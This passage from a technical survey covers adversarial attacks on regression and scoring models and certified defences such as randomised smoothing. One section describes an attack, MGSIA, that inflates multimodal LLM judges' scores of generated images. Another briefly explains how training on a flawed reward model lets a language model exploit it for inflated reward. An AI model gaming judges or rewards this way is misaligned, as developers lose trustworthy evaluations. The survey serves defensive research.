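In a benchmark presented at the AI conference AAAI in 2024, Antsiferova and colleagues tested 15 no-reference predictors against nine attacks, all of which try to raise the score. The predictors use different scales, so the researchers first rescaled each one's clean scores to run from 0 to 1. The size of a rescaled rise therefore depends on the highest and lowest clean scores. If the clean scores run from 20 to 80, a rise of 6 points becomes 0.10, but a single picture with a clean score of 140 would reduce it to 0.05. The researchers then transformed every predictor's scores to match the distribution of scores from MDTVSFA, the predictor that agrees best with human ratings. Leaving out this second step did not change the ranking.

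These are the results for eight of the predictors, over all attacks:

| Predictor | Abs. gain | Rel. gain | W | E | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANIQA | 0.104 | 0.078 | 0.175 | 0.207 | 0.986 |
| NIMA | 0.170 | 0.115 | 0.170 | 0.239 | 1.152 |
| RANK-IQA | 0.184 | 0.120 | 0.184 | 0.285 | 0.843 |
| META-IQA | 0.241 | 0.182 | 0.241 | 0.324 | 1.168 |
| CLIP-IQA | 0.256 | 0.184 | 0.256 | 0.424 | 0.702 |
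| MDTVSFA | 0.279 | 0.186 | 0.279 | 0.447 | 0.990 |
| WSP | 0.380 | 0.276 | 0.380 | 0.449 | 0.893 |
| FPR | 2.591 | 1.730 | 2.591 | 1.409 | −0.229 |

FPR is the least robust by every measure. On average, the attacks raised its scores by more than 2.5 times the range of its clean scores.

Antsiferova and colleagues report that all the measures except R produce very similar rankings, and they attribute the exception to R's logarithm. META-IQA is fifth of the 15 by absolute gain but first by R, while RANK-IQA drops from third to sixth. META-IQA's R may be high because the scores of many pictures barely moved, as in the example with three pictures.

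The agreement among the other four measures is weaker evidence than it seems because they are nearly the same measure. When an attack shifts the whole distribution of scores upward, the Wasserstein score equals the absolute gain. The two match to three decimal places for 13 of the 15 predictors.

MANIQA is the clearest exception, with a Wasserstein score of 0.175 and an absolute gain of 0.104. Some universal perturbations, which add the same pattern to every picture, lowered its scores and so offset part of the rises in the average. An attacker who wants a high score would not use a pattern that lowers it. MANIQA ranks first overall but twelfth of 15 against I-FGSM, an attack that adjusts each picture in ten steps. Its energy score against that attack is 1.403, compared with 0.836 for CLIP-IQA, which comes first.

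Moscow State University's online leaderboard (MSU, 2023) covers more than 40 predictors. The university added 23 in September 2024, including full-reference ones, and still reports the same five measures. The formulas on its methodology page reverse the sign of the Wasserstein and energy scores, so anyone who recomputes them should follow the published paper. A companion project on defences, *Guardians of Image Quality* (Gushchin, 2024), lists 30 defences tested on nine predictors and 14 attacks, and a study with more than 60,000 human votes.

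### Does the order of the pictures survive?

For a search engine or a competition, the order of the scores matters more than their level. If an attack raises every score by 20 points, the absolute gain is large but the winner is the same. Testers measure order with Spearman's rank correlation:

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6}{N(N^2-1)}\sum_{j=1}^{N}(r'_j-r_j)^2$$

For N pictures without ties, r_j and r′_j are the ranks of picture j in the two lists. The correlation is 1 if both lists have the same order and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. In the example with three pictures, it is 1 for the even rise, −0.5 for the single large rise and −1 for the reversal.

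Yang and colleagues argue that most attacks are designed only to change individual scores and may leave the order of the pictures nearly intact. One older attack changed the scores of the predictor DBCNN by an average of 10 points out of 100, but lowered their rank correlation with human ratings only from 0.87 to 0.84. Yang and colleagues' own attack, SMA, is designed to disrupt the order as well. The table shows results for MANIQA on 232 test pictures.

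| Attack | Average change in score | Average change in rank | Rank correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.83 |
| UAP | 4.3 | 17 | 0.75 |
| P-attack | 29.8 | 71 | 0.14 |
| SMA | 29.8 | 110 | −0.44 |

P-attack and SMA moved the scores equally far, but P-attack left the order of the pictures close to random, while SMA nearly reversed it. For comparison, a random shuffle of 232 pictures would change each rank by about 77 places on average, and a complete reversal would change it by 116.

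Measures of movement and order can also disagree about which attack is strongest. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SEGA*, tested attacks computed on other models and then used against a predictor that the attacker cannot inspect. Their own attack, SEGA, lowers scores above 50 and raises the rest, so it doesn't purely inflate. Against the predictor HyperIQA, on a set of photographs called CLIVE, three attacks each came first on one measure:

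| Attack | Average change in score | R | Rank correlation, before and after | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OUAP | **16.8** | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| Kor | 16.5 | **0.78** | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| SEGA | 12.2 | 0.88 | **0.68** | 0.86 |

SEGA moved the scores least but changed their order most. This is probably partly because it pushes high scores down and low scores up, which brings them together in the middle, where they can easily change places. In other tests too, the distance scores moved was a poor guide to how much their order changed. On the KonIQ-10k dataset, one attack moved the scores of the predictor LIQE by 25 points and left a rank correlation of 0.83, while a different attack moved the scores of LinearityIQA by only 6 points and left a rank correlation of 0.56.

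Rank correlation can also show whether a defence works. *BiRQA* (Gushchin, Vatolin and Antsiferova, 2026) presents a full-reference predictor and compares ways of training it against attacks. Adversarial training needs a correct output for each altered picture, and here too the true value is missing. Standard adversarial training reuses the original rating, although the alteration may have made the picture slightly worse. An earlier method adjusts the rating. The paper's own method, anchored training, needs no new rating. It leaves some pictures in each batch unaltered as anchors, and penalises the predictor if an altered picture scores above the anchor rated just higher than its original or below the anchor rated just lower.

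| Training | Clean | FGSM | C&W | AutoAttack | FACPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.954 | 0.568 | 0.295 | 0.350 | 0.503 |
| Standard adversarial | 0.902 | 0.571 | 0.291 | 0.357 | 0.502 |
| With adjusted ratings | 0.907 | 0.801 | 0.573 | 0.560 | 0.788 |
| Anchored | 0.941 | 0.832 | 0.610 | 0.597 | 0.813 |

The values are rank correlations with human ratings, without an attack and under four attacks that were not used in training. Standard adversarial training lowered accuracy on clean pictures with almost no benefit. Adjusting the ratings produced most of the improvement under attack. Anchored training then added another 0.03 to 0.04 and recovered most of the accuracy lost on clean pictures.

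In all of these tests, the attacker altered every picture. A competitor can usually alter only their own, so a stable rank correlation is less reassuring. If an attack raises all three example scores by 0.25, the order stays the same and the correlation is 1. But if only the owner of the lowest-scoring picture uses the attack, that picture's score rises from 0.20 to 0.45 and it overtakes the picture at 0.40. A test for this threat would alter one competitor's pictures at a time and report how many places they gain.

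### Scores with a ceiling

To judge generated pictures, developers also use general-purpose AI models that accept images and text. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2026) tested two such models, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, on 750 generated pictures and the descriptions used to generate them. It used several scoring methods. VQAScore is the probability that the model answers "Yes" when asked whether the picture matches the description. DSG breaks the description into many small yes-or-no questions. VIEScore prompts the model for a numerical rating. The table gives average scores out of 100 before and after the paper's own attack, MGSIA.

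| Judge | Method | Clean | Attacked | Rise | Share of available room |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | VQAScore | 63.0 | 98.6 | 35.6 | 96% |
| LLaVA | DSG | 87.4 | 98.1 | 10.7 | 85% |
| LLaVA | VIEScore | 89.2 | 89.9 | 0.7 | 7% |
| Qwen | VQAScore | 75.4 | 89.0 | 13.6 | 55% |
| Qwen | DSG | 82.4 | 96.6 | 14.3 | 81% |
| Qwen | VIEScore | 82.0 | 93.2 | 11.2 | 62% |

Wang and colleagues report the rise in points. The last column divides that rise by the distance from the clean average to 100, which amounts to a targeted RED with the maximum score as the target. For LLaVA, VQAScore rose by more than three times as many points as DSG, but DSG started much closer to 100, and the attack covered most of the remaining distance in both cases. LLaVA's VIEScore also started near 100, but it hardly moved even relative to the distance left.

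Random noise changed the average scores by at most 0.8 points, so the rises came from the design of the perturbations. The attack is meant to make the judge answer "Yes" to questions generated in the style of VQAScore and DSG, which may explain why LLaVA's scores rose most under those two methods.

### Scores used as rewards

Scores can become inflated without an outside attacker. A reward model predicts how highly people would rate a language model's answer, and developers use its score as the reward when they train the language model. Training then reinforces whatever raises the score, including answers that exploit flaws in the reward model without being better. Wang and colleagues warn that inflated judge scores could similarly steer the training of image generators in the wrong direction.

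Training often improves the answers, so using the absolute gain in reward would count real improvement as inflation. Suppose training raises the average reward from 5 to 8 on a ten-point scale, while people's ratings of the same answers rise from 5 to 6. Then 1 point of the 3-point gain is real improvement and 2 points are inflation. To separate the two, the tester needs ratings that weren't used in training, either from people or from a separate model that doesn't share the reward model's flaws.

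Similarly, Antsiferova and colleagues note that some video encoders have a setting that optimises the output for VMAF, a learned quality score, and that this can make the video look worse. In a 2021 comparison, the encoders with the highest VMAF scores were not the ones people rated highest.

### False details in a property valuation

In property valuation, a true value does exist, and a seller who lies about a house changes its description but not its fair price. *Countering adversarial evasion in regression analysis* (Benfield, Vuong and Zemkoho, 2025) gives the example of two houses that are identical except that one is 1 kilometre from the nearest station and the other is 4 kilometres away. The owner of the farther house may understate the distance to get a higher valuation, but claiming that the house is right next to the station would be too easy to expose.

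They model this as a game in which the valuer moves first and chooses the weights w of a linear model. The seller, whose house has the true features x⁰ and the true price y, then picks false features x to bring the valuation close to a higher target z = y + ν:

$$\min_x\;(w^\top x-z)^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac{x\cdot x^0}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert x^0\rVert}\ge\delta$$

The constraint requires the false description to resemble the true one, as measured by cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between the two lists of features. If several false descriptions serve the seller equally well, the valuer prepares for the one that causes the largest error. This assumption makes the model "pessimistic". The valuer then chooses the weights that minimise the average squared error on honest and false descriptions together.

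Benfield and colleagues tested the method on data about 414 houses and 4,898 wines, whose producers might misreport the contents. They altered a tenth of the examples in each test set, with targets two standard deviations above the true values. They then compared the method's mean squared error with that of ordinary linear regression and an older game-based method. The new method did best when the adversary simulated in training could alter only one or two examples. When that adversary could alter many more, the error rose to about the level of ordinary regression, because the model had been trained against a stronger adversary than the one in the test.

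A valuer would want two separate figures: the average gain from lying, which is the valuation of the false description minus that of the true one, and the error for honest sellers. Mean squared error doesn't show how much a liar gains. Suppose a test set contains nine honest sellers and one liar. One model values the honest sellers' houses exactly and the liar's £60,000 too high. Another values the liar's house exactly but is off by £20,000 on each of the other nine. Both have the same mean squared error, since 60² = 9 × 20².

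The study also measured how far the adversary changed each feature and took a small change as a sign that the feature is easy to exploit. In a linear model, a small change may instead mean that the feature has little weight, so lying about it would barely affect the valuation. Multiplying each change by the feature's weight would show how much that change added to the valuation.

The similarity constraint does not stop a seller from multiplying all the features by the same number, because this leaves the angle between the two descriptions unchanged. Suppose a house has a size of 0.5 and a distance from the station of 0.4 on normalised scales, with weights of 0.8 and −0.2. Its valuation is 0.32. If the seller overstates both features by 25%, the valuation also rises by 25%, to 0.40, while the cosine similarity stays at 1. As the model is written, a seller could reach any higher target in this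 way, however strict the similarity threshold.

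## Can limits on the attacker's influence be proved?

The scores described so far come from attacks that somebody ran, and a stronger attack might have done more harm. To rule that out, a tester has to reason about every permitted perturbation at once. Together these perturbations produce the reachable set, which contains all the predictions an attacker can obtain for an input x within the budget:

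$$\mathcal{Y}(x)=\{f_\theta(x+\delta):\delta\in S\}$$

The worst possible loss of accuracy depends on the point in this set farthest from the truth. The best possible targeted attack ends at the point nearest the target. A semi-targeted attack can reach the constraint band only if the band overlaps the set.

A certificate encloses the whole reachable set in a larger region, which proves an upper limit on the attacker's influence. An attack finds only individual points in the set, so it gives a lower bound on the attacker's maximum influence.

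### One output and several

Suppose a linear model has weights 2 and −1 and predicts 5. With a maximum-norm budget of 0.1, an attacker can move the prediction by up to 0.1 × (2 + 1) = 0.3 in either direction, so the reachable set is the interval from 4.7 to 5.3.

If the truth is 4.8 and the target is 6, the upward attack produces the lowest PRS and DRS possible within the budget. It increases the error from 0.2 to 0.5, for a PRS of exp(1 − 2.5) = 0.22, and shortens the distance to the target from 1 to 0.7, for a DRS of exp(1 − 1/0.7) = 0.65. The attacker can reach a band from 5.2 to 5.6 but not one from 5.5 to 6.

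For a single linear output, the number 0.3 fully describes the reachable set for every input. A nonlinear model may need two numbers, because an attacker may be able to push the prediction further up than down. With several outputs, the largest possible shift of each output does not fully describe the reachable set.

The trader in the earlier example wants to turn the forecast (54, 46) into (46, 54) when the truth is (50, 50). Suppose an attack can move each hour's forecast by up to 8 megawatts in either of two models, but only in the same direction in the first model and only in opposite directions in the second.

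| How an attack can move the two hours | Largest shift (RMSE) | Lowest PRS | Lowest DRS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only together | 8 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| Only in opposite directions | 8 | 0.14 | 0.00 |

The first model is safe from the trader, but the second lets him reach his target. A certificate that bounds each hour's prediction separately encloses both models' reachable sets in the same square, which has the trader's target at one corner. This certificate is valid for both models but cannot show that the first is safe. The tester could instead certify the quantity the trader cares about, the second hour's prediction minus the first's, which no attack on the first model can change.

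### Lipschitz bounds

The oldest kind of guarantee limits how steep the model can be. A model has Lipschitz constant L if its output never changes by more than L times the size of the input change:

$$|f_\theta(x+\delta)-f_\theta(x)|\le L\,\lVert\delta\rVert$$

For the linear model above, L is 3 under the maximum norm and √5 under the Euclidean norm, and an attacker can reach the bound exactly. Chu (2026), in *Concave Certificates*, notes that Lipschitz bounds on the worst-case loss are likewise tight for linear models but often conservative for other models.

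In deep networks, much of the looseness in the Lipschitz bound comes from multiplying the constants of individual layers. Suppose one layer doubles the first of two numbers and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a Euclidean Lipschitz constant of 2, so the bound is 4. But the two layers together leave every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. After five such pairs, the bound is 1,024 and the true constant is still 1.

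The gradient at the input measures the steepness where the model is being used, but Chu points out that a gradient estimate holds only as the budget shrinks to zero and is not a true upper bound. For example, f(x) = x² has a gradient of 0 at x = 0, which suggests that an attacker can't change the output, yet a budget of 0.5 can move it by 0.25.

Chu's alternative starts from a curve showing the largest rise in loss that an input change of size t can cause. The attacker's budget can be an average over the whole dataset, so an attacker can leave most examples alone and change a few a lot. Suppose the loss stays at 0 until an input moves by 1, then jumps to 10. With an average budget of 0.1, the attacker can move a tenth of the data by 1 and raise the average loss by 1. Chu therefore replaces the curve with the smallest concave curve on or above it, which gives a bound of exactly 1 in this example.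 No Lipschitz constant exists here because the loss jumps. In a regression test on real data, a version of the bound for neural networks was tighter than the Lipschitz certificate.

Another approach, interval bound propagation, computes a range for every number inside the network, layer by layer, through to the output. It can also lose information. For example, if two internal numbers both equal x, and x can vary by 0.1 either way, their difference is always 0, but subtracting their ranges gives −0.2 to 0.2. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, add that such methods take too much time and memory for complex models or high-dimensional data. They say Lipschitz methods are sometimes ten times faster than the main alternative, randomised smoothing, but work with fewer architectures and can often certify only smaller perturbations.

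### Smoothing a model with noise

Randomised smoothing produces a certificate without analysing the network's interior. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the input many times, runs the original model (the "base model") on each noisy copy and combines the predictions into one. The certificate applies to this smoothed model, which the developer must use in place of the base model.

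The guarantee is possible because the distributions of noisy inputs before and after the attack overlap. Changing the input by r in Euclidean distance shifts the distribution by r, so the overlap is large when r is small compared with σ. An event that had a probability of 50% before the attack therefore has a probability of at most Φ(r/σ) after it, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most z. For r/σ = 0.5, this limit is 69%.

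The simplest way to combine the predictions is to average them. *Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Curry and colleagues, 2020) shows that this gives weak guarantees for regression, because the bound on an average depends on the lowest and highest values the model could output. If the output has no limits, the bound guarantees nothing. If a wind forecast can be anywhere from 0 to 100 megawatts and the smoothed prediction is 50, the bound guarantees only that an attacker with r/σ = 0.5 cannot move the prediction outside the range from 30.9 to 69.1.

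Chiang and colleagues use the median instead. After any attack of size less than r, the smoothed prediction stays between two percentiles of the noisy predictions made from the clean input:

$$h_{\Phi(-r/\sigma)}(x)\;\le\;h_{50\%}(x+\delta)\;\le\;h_{\Phi(r/\sigma)}(x)$$

Here h_p is the value below which a share p of the noisy predictions fall. For r/σ = 0.5, the bounds are the 31st and 69th percentiles. If the noisy wind forecasts are normally distributed around 50 with a standard deviation of 4, the certified range is 48 to 52. This is much narrower than the range for the average because it depends on the spread of the noisy predictions rather than on the most extreme possible forecast.

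Chiang and colleagues applied the method to object detectors, which predict the coordinates of boxes around objects. With σ = 0.25 and perturbations of up to 0.36, the certified range for each coordinate runs roughly from the 7th to the 93rd percentile. They certified the four coordinates of a box separately, then chose the combination of lower and upper bounds, out of 16, that overlaps least with the correct box. The attacker may be unable to produce that combination, so the bound on overlap is valid but may be pessimistic.

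*Certifiably Robust Image Watermark* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) directly bounds how far an attacker can move a watermark detector's final score. The score is the share of bits read from an image that match a secret watermark, and the detector classes the image as AI-generated if the score reaches a threshold. To forge the watermark, an attacker has to raise the score to that threshold. If the threshold is 0.80 and the certified range for a genuine photograph is 0.45 to 0.62, no perturbation of the certified size can succeed. Smoothing the score worked better than smoothing the bits and then counting the matches. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to correlations between bits, which smoothing the score takes into account.

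The same percentile bounds can limit how much an attacker can inflate a predicted score. *FS-IQA* (2025) uses them to give image-quality scores certified lower and upper limits.

### Certificates that hold with a probability

In *RS-Reg*, Rekavandi, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2024) ask a different question: how far can an attacker change the input before too many predictions become unacceptable? The user chooses an accepted range around the correct output and the probability P with which predictions must stay inside it. If noisy predictions from the clean input fall inside the range with probability p_A, they still do so with probability at least P after any attack of Euclidean size up to

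$$R=\sigma\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(P)\big)$$

R is called the certified radius. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.98 and P = 0.80, R is 0.5 × (2.05 − 0.84) = 0.61. If p_A is below P, the requirement fails even without an attack, so there is no certificate.

This formula covers single noisy predictions. For the average of many predictions, *RS-Reg* requires the output to be bounded, because one extreme prediction can move an average any distance. If 99 noisy forecasts are each 50 megawatts and one is 5,000 megawatts, their average is 99.5 megawatts.

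*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized α-Smoothing for Regression Models* (Rekavandi, Farokhi and colleagues, 2024) removes this requirement by using a trimmed average. The method sorts the noisy predictions, discards a share α from each end and averages the rest. With α = 0 this is the ordinary average, and as α approaches one half it becomes the median. The trimmed average is certain to be acceptable if no more than a share α of the noisy predictions are unacceptable, because trimming removes them even if they all lie on one side.

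Suppose each of 50 noisy predictions has a 90% chance of being acceptable. Without trimming, the guarantee requires all 50 to be acceptable, which happens 0.5% of the time. Trimming with α = 0.15 raises the guaranteed probability to 94%, and α = 0.2 raises it to 99%. Trimming also increases the certified radius if α is large enough. In the example with a radius of 0.61, using 50 predictions and α = 0.4 increases the radius to about 0.84, because the trimmed average has an 80% chance of being acceptable even if each prediction has only about a 65% chance.

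They tested α-smoothing on a network that estimates a camera's location from its picture. For one scene, they accepted deviations of up to 5 metres with P = 0.8. They could certify most pictures, but not some with poor lighting, an awkward perspective or obstructed views. They summarise accuracy and robustness in a "certified error", which adds 1.5 metres to the location error of any picture whose radius is smaller than the perturbation being considered. Trimming lowered the median certified error in all three scenes, but the size of the improvement depends partly on the researchers' choice of 1.5 metres.

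For models with several outputs, both methods compute a radius for each output and keep the smallest. The probability P applies to each output separately. If each hour of an eight-hour wind forecast stays acceptable with probability 0.9, the probability that all eight stay acceptable could be as low as 0.2.

### Using the variance and the gradient

Counting acceptable predictions ignores how far the others miss. Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, published at the machine learning conference ICML, use the variance of the noisy predictions instead. If C is an upper bound on this variance and s is the shift that the user tolerates in the smoothed (averaged) prediction, the certified radius is

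$$R=\sigma\sqrt{\log\!\left(1+\frac{s^2}{C}\right)}$$

With σ = 0.5, s = 5 and C = 25, this gives 0.5 × √(log 2), or about 0.42. The output can be unbounded, as long as its variance under noise is finite.

The formula follows from a bound on how far an attack can shift the average prediction. An attack of size R reweights the noisy inputs, making some more likely and others less. The shift in the average prediction equals the covariance between the predictions and these weights, which can't exceed the product of their standard deviations. The standard deviation of the predictions is at most √C, and for Gaussian noise that of the weights is √(exp(R²/σ²) − 1). Setting the product equal to s and solving for R gives the formula.

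The variance alone doesn't show whether the predictions vary because the model has a steady slope or because it jumps around. Zhang and Frank therefore also estimate G, the gradient of the smoothed model. The largest shift that an attack of size R can cause is then

$$\Delta_{\max}(R)=\sqrt{C-\sigma^2\lVert G\rVert^2}\,\sqrt{e^{R^2/\sigma^2}-1-R^2/\sigma^2}\;+\;R\,\lVert G\rVert$$

The slope accounts for σ²‖G‖² of the variance, and an attacker can use it to move the output by at most ‖G‖ per unit of input change. The first term covers the remaining variance. If the model is linear, no variance remains and the bound equals the exact answer, R‖G‖. In the numerical example, a gradient of length 2 increases the certified radius from 0.42 to about 0.49. Unlike the gradient estimates that Chu criticises, this is a true upper bound, because it also limits the effect of everything the gradient leaves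 out.

Zhang and Frank tested the method on a network that predicts how far a handwritten digit has been rotated, using 100 images of 784 pixels and a tolerance of 10 degrees. They also used the mean prediction and the known range of the output, which tighten the bounds further. The table gives each method's results at its best noise level. The last column shows the share of images for which the prediction was within 10 degrees of the truth and the certified radius was at least 0.15.

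| Method | Noise σ | Mean certified radius | Correct and certified to 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, variance and range | 0.06 | 0.090 | 2% |
| Mean, variance, range and gradient | 0.75 | 0.210 | 95% |
| α-smoothing | 0.06 | 0.120 | 39% |

The new method did worse than α-smoothing without the gradient, but adding the gradient more than doubled the mean radius, partly because the method could then benefit from much stronger noise. On a second task, estimating people's ages from photographs with a tolerance of 6 years, the mean radius was 2.15 with the gradient, 1.65 without it and 0.82 for α-smoothing, which certified nothing for 59 of the 100 pictures.

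### Which prediction should the guarantee surround?

The comparison with α-smoothing is imperfect because the two methods guarantee different things. α-smoothing limits how far the smoothed model's output under attack can be from the base model's clean prediction. Zhang and Frank object that developers deploy the smoothed model, so users need to know how far an attack can move that model's prediction. They add that α-smoothing cannot simply use the smoothed model's prediction as the reference point, because that prediction is random and the proof requires a fixed value.

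The objection is sound, but a guarantee around the base prediction is still informative. If the smoothed prediction stays within s of the same point both with and without the attack, the attack can't have moved it by more than 2s. Unlike the new guarantee, the α-smoothing guarantee also limits how far the noise itself can move the prediction from the base model's prediction.

This extra requirement probably explains part of the gap in the results. For σ of 0.5 or more, α-smoothing certified none of the rotated digits. Zhang and Frank attribute this to too few noisy predictions falling inside the accepted range, which can happen when strong noise shifts the predictions away from the base prediction at the centre. A further comparison with median smoothing, whose bounds surround the smoothed model's prediction, would help to separate the benefit of the gradient from the effect of the choice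 of centre.

### What a certificate implies for the PRS and the DRS

A certified shift s can be converted into minimum values for the PRS and the DRS. The conversion follows from the definitions of the scores and the triangle inequality, and none of the certification papers discussed here derives it. Let e be the clean error, d the clean distance to the target and s the largest possible shift, all measured as RMSE and all for the smoothed model. The attacked error is then at most e + s, and the attacked distance to the target is at least d − s. If d is greater than s, and ignoring the constant γ,

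$$\mathrm{PRS}\ge e^{-s/e}\qquad\qquad \mathrm{DRS}\ge e^{-s/(d-s)}$$

For the trader's forecast, e = 4 and d = 8. If a certificate limits the shift to 2 megawatts, the PRS cannot fall below exp(−0.5) = 0.61, and the DRS cannot fall below exp(−2/6) = 0.72. These floors hold for every attack within the certified radius, including attacks not yet invented. The DRS floor also applies to a constraint band if d is the clean distance to the band.

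With β = 1, the two floors give a TARS of 0.66, but no attack on this forecast can reach it because each floor requires a different forecast. The forecast that minimises the PRS is (56, 44), which moves away from the target, while the one that minimises the DRS is (52, 48), which is more accurate than the clean forecast. In the linear example, the truth and the target lie on opposite sides of the prediction, so the upward attack reaches both floors at once.

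Like the scores, the floors are too sensitive to small clean errors and nearby targets. With a clean error of 0.1 megawatts, the same certificate guarantees a PRS of only 0.000000002, and if the target is less than 2 megawatts away, it gives no useful floor for the DRS. The shift s in megawatts is easier to interpret than either floor, and anyone who knows e and d can calculate the floors from it.

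When each output has its own certificate, the overall s is the root mean square of the individual shifts. For the eight-hour forecast, the tester also has to make sure that all eight certificates hold at the same time, or the floors will hold with a lower probability than stated.

### What smoothing costs

Noise can make the model less accurate. In the age experiment, the base model was off by 6.73 years on average, and the smoothed model's error grew with the noise level. A guarantee that an attack cannot move the estimate by more than 6 years therefore allows a shift smaller than the model's average error without an attack.

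*Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues, 2026) used smoothing as a defence without computing certificates. The study averaged 20 noisy predictions of where a vehicle would drive next, and measured the average distance in metres between predicted and actual positions. The attacks could alter the vehicle's past path by up to 1 metre. The table shows three of the study's comparisons, with noise of about 0.25 metres added either to the past positions or to the steering and acceleration that produced them.

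| Model and setting | Smoothing | Clean error | Attacked error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAPT, left turns | none | 1.17 | 2.95 |
| | steering and acceleration | 1.16 | 1.43 |
| Trajectron++, roundabouts | none | 0.12 | 6.34 |
| | steering and acceleration, also in training | 0.38 | 1.10 |
| ADAPT, roundabouts | none | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| | positions | 1.50 | 1.64 |

In the first comparison, smoothing halved the attacked error without raising the clean error. In the second, it cut the attacked error by more than 80% but tripled the clean error. In the third, it made the model much less accurate with and without an attack, yet a PRS calculated from these averages would rise from 0.68 to 0.91.

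A certificate also needs far more computation than a prediction. Zhang and Frank ran the network on 10,000 noisy copies of each digit image, which took 5 to 10 seconds per image on a powerful graphics processor. That delay may be acceptable for an hourly wind forecast, but not for a steering system.

### How much of the threat is covered

A radius of 0.210 is small for an image of 784 pixels. It allows the attacker to change one pixel by 21% of the brightness range, or every pixel by 0.75%. Zhang and Frank also searched for attacks on their smoothed model. On the 82 images where they found an attack within the search's limits, the smallest successful attack they found was on average 3.4 times as large as the certified radius. The true limit normally lies between the two, since the certified radius may be too small and the search may have missed a smaller attack.

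For two images, however, the search found an attack inside the certified radius, in one case at only 39% of it. Zhang and Frank attribute these failures to sampling error. Every smoothing method must estimate its guarantee from a finite number of noisy predictions. Methods that count predictions can use exact confidence limits, but the limits Zhang and Frank use for the variance and gradient are accurate only for large samples. The 2% failure rate is below the 5% they allowed for. Even so, such a certificate holds only with high confidence, so a tester should report the confidence level with it.

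The number of inputs causes a bigger problem. Heinrich and colleagues' attacks could change every wind speed by up to 0.15 standardised units. For the LSTM's eight wind speeds, the Euclidean size of such a change is at most 0.15 × √8 = 0.42, about the same as the radius in the numerical example above. For the CNN's 42,500 wind speeds, it can reach 0.15 × √42,500 = 31. Certifying that radius with noise of a similar size would require adding noise of about 31 standard deviations to every wind speed, which would erase the weather map. Theoretical work cited by Zhang and Frank suggests that this limit is inherent to smoothing, and that the certified radius has to shrink relative to the noise as the number of inputs grows if the model is to stay accurate.

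A certified radius, like an attack's budget, means little without its norm. A Euclidean radius of 0.42 covers a change of only 0.002 to each of the CNN's inputs. Cullen and colleagues warn that a mismatch between the certified norm and the attacker's can create a false sense of security. They also note that rotating or shifting an image can change it greatly by any of these norms while the image still looks natural. Similarly, a weather map in which a storm arrives an hour late can differ greatly from the original by these norms and still look natural.

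Cullen and colleagues mainly argue that certificates do not yet amount to security. A certificate shows that predictions near a given input are stable, but not that they are correct or that the input is genuine. Suppose an attacker alters an input to raise a wind forecast from 50 to 58 megawatts, and the system certifies that input changes within a certain radius can't move the new forecast by more than 2. The attacker's change must have exceeded that radius, because otherwise the original forecast would have been at least 56. The certificate is true but useless here, and the operator sees nothing unusual. Cullen and colleagues add that attackers who can see the certificates learn where not to search, and that users who hear the word "guarantee" may drop other safeguards.

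They acknowledge the opposing view that even a partial guarantee improves security, but think false confidence is the more likely result. Their paper deals mainly with classifiers, and it offers arguments about how people might behave, not measurements. Most of its objections concern systems in use, where nobody knows whether an input is genuine. In a laboratory test, the tester starts from inputs known to be clean, so a certified shift does limit the effect of any attack within the stated norm and radius.

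## What can make a robustness score misleading?

Certificates are still too loose or too slow for many regression models, so testers usually attack a model and score the result. That score depends partly on the tester's choices, such as which attack to run and how to average the results. These choices can affect every measure described so far, and some can reverse a ranking of models.

### Weak attacks

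A PRS or DRS obtained from an attack is only an upper limit on the model's robustness, because a stronger attack might do more damage. A high score can mean that the model is robust or that the attack was weak.

Gradient attacks such as PGD fail if something in the model blocks the gradient. Suppose a wind power model first rounds the wind speed to the nearest metre per second. At a wind speed of 7.4, a tiny change doesn't affect the output, so the gradient is zero and PGD never changes the input. But if an attacker tries 7.6, the model rounds to 8 instead of 7, and the power forecast jumps.

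Zhang and colleagues suspect that something similar protects the foundation model TimeMoE from PGD. TimeMoE contains many small subnetworks, called experts, and a gate that selects which of them process each part of the input. This switching probably disrupts the gradients. On all eight datasets, TimeMoE had a higher RED under the query attack SimBA than under PGD. The table shows the results for weather data from Jena, Germany.

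| Model | RED under PGD | RED under SimBA | Higher of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniTS | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| TimeMoE | 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Moirai | 0.64 | 0.13 | 0.64 |
| TimesFM | 38.32 | 2.19 | 38.32 |

TimeMoE looks by far the most robust of the four models when tested with PGD alone, but it comes third when tested with SimBA alone. If the tester uses the stronger attack for each model, TimeMoE is practically level with UniTS. Even 0.41 may be too low, because SimBA's success depends on the patterns it tries. Zhang and colleagues found that wavelets (short bursts of oscillation) worked better than smooth waves or changes to single time steps.

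PGD can also fail on a model with usable gradients. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* attacks Spacetime, a forecasting model built entirely from smooth operations. On data on US births, PGD with a small step size raised the MAE only from 379.1 to 379.5. An attack that used no gradients raised it to 922.4. It only rescaled the input series, by an amount calculated to keep the forecast error just below a detector's alarm threshold. A PRS computed from these averages would be 1.00 for the first attack and 0.24 for the second.

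Untargeted attacks can also miss the largest error because they start in whichever direction first increases the error. Suppose the true output is 50 megawatts and the clean forecast is 52. The gradient of the error pushes the forecast up, but within the budget the forecast can rise only to 55, while it could fall to 30. PGD ends with an error of 5 and misses the error of 20. Silva and colleagues found a similar problem when they tested AURORA on a classifier of network traffic. One untargeted attack changed the predicted class of 68.8% of 1,000 records. The same method changed 73.7% when it aimed for one particular class, even though the untargeted version could succeed with any change of class.

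*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) therefore includes targeted runs in its untargeted tests of image classifiers. For a model with a single output, the equivalent is to push each forecast up in one run and down in another, then keep the larger of the two errors.

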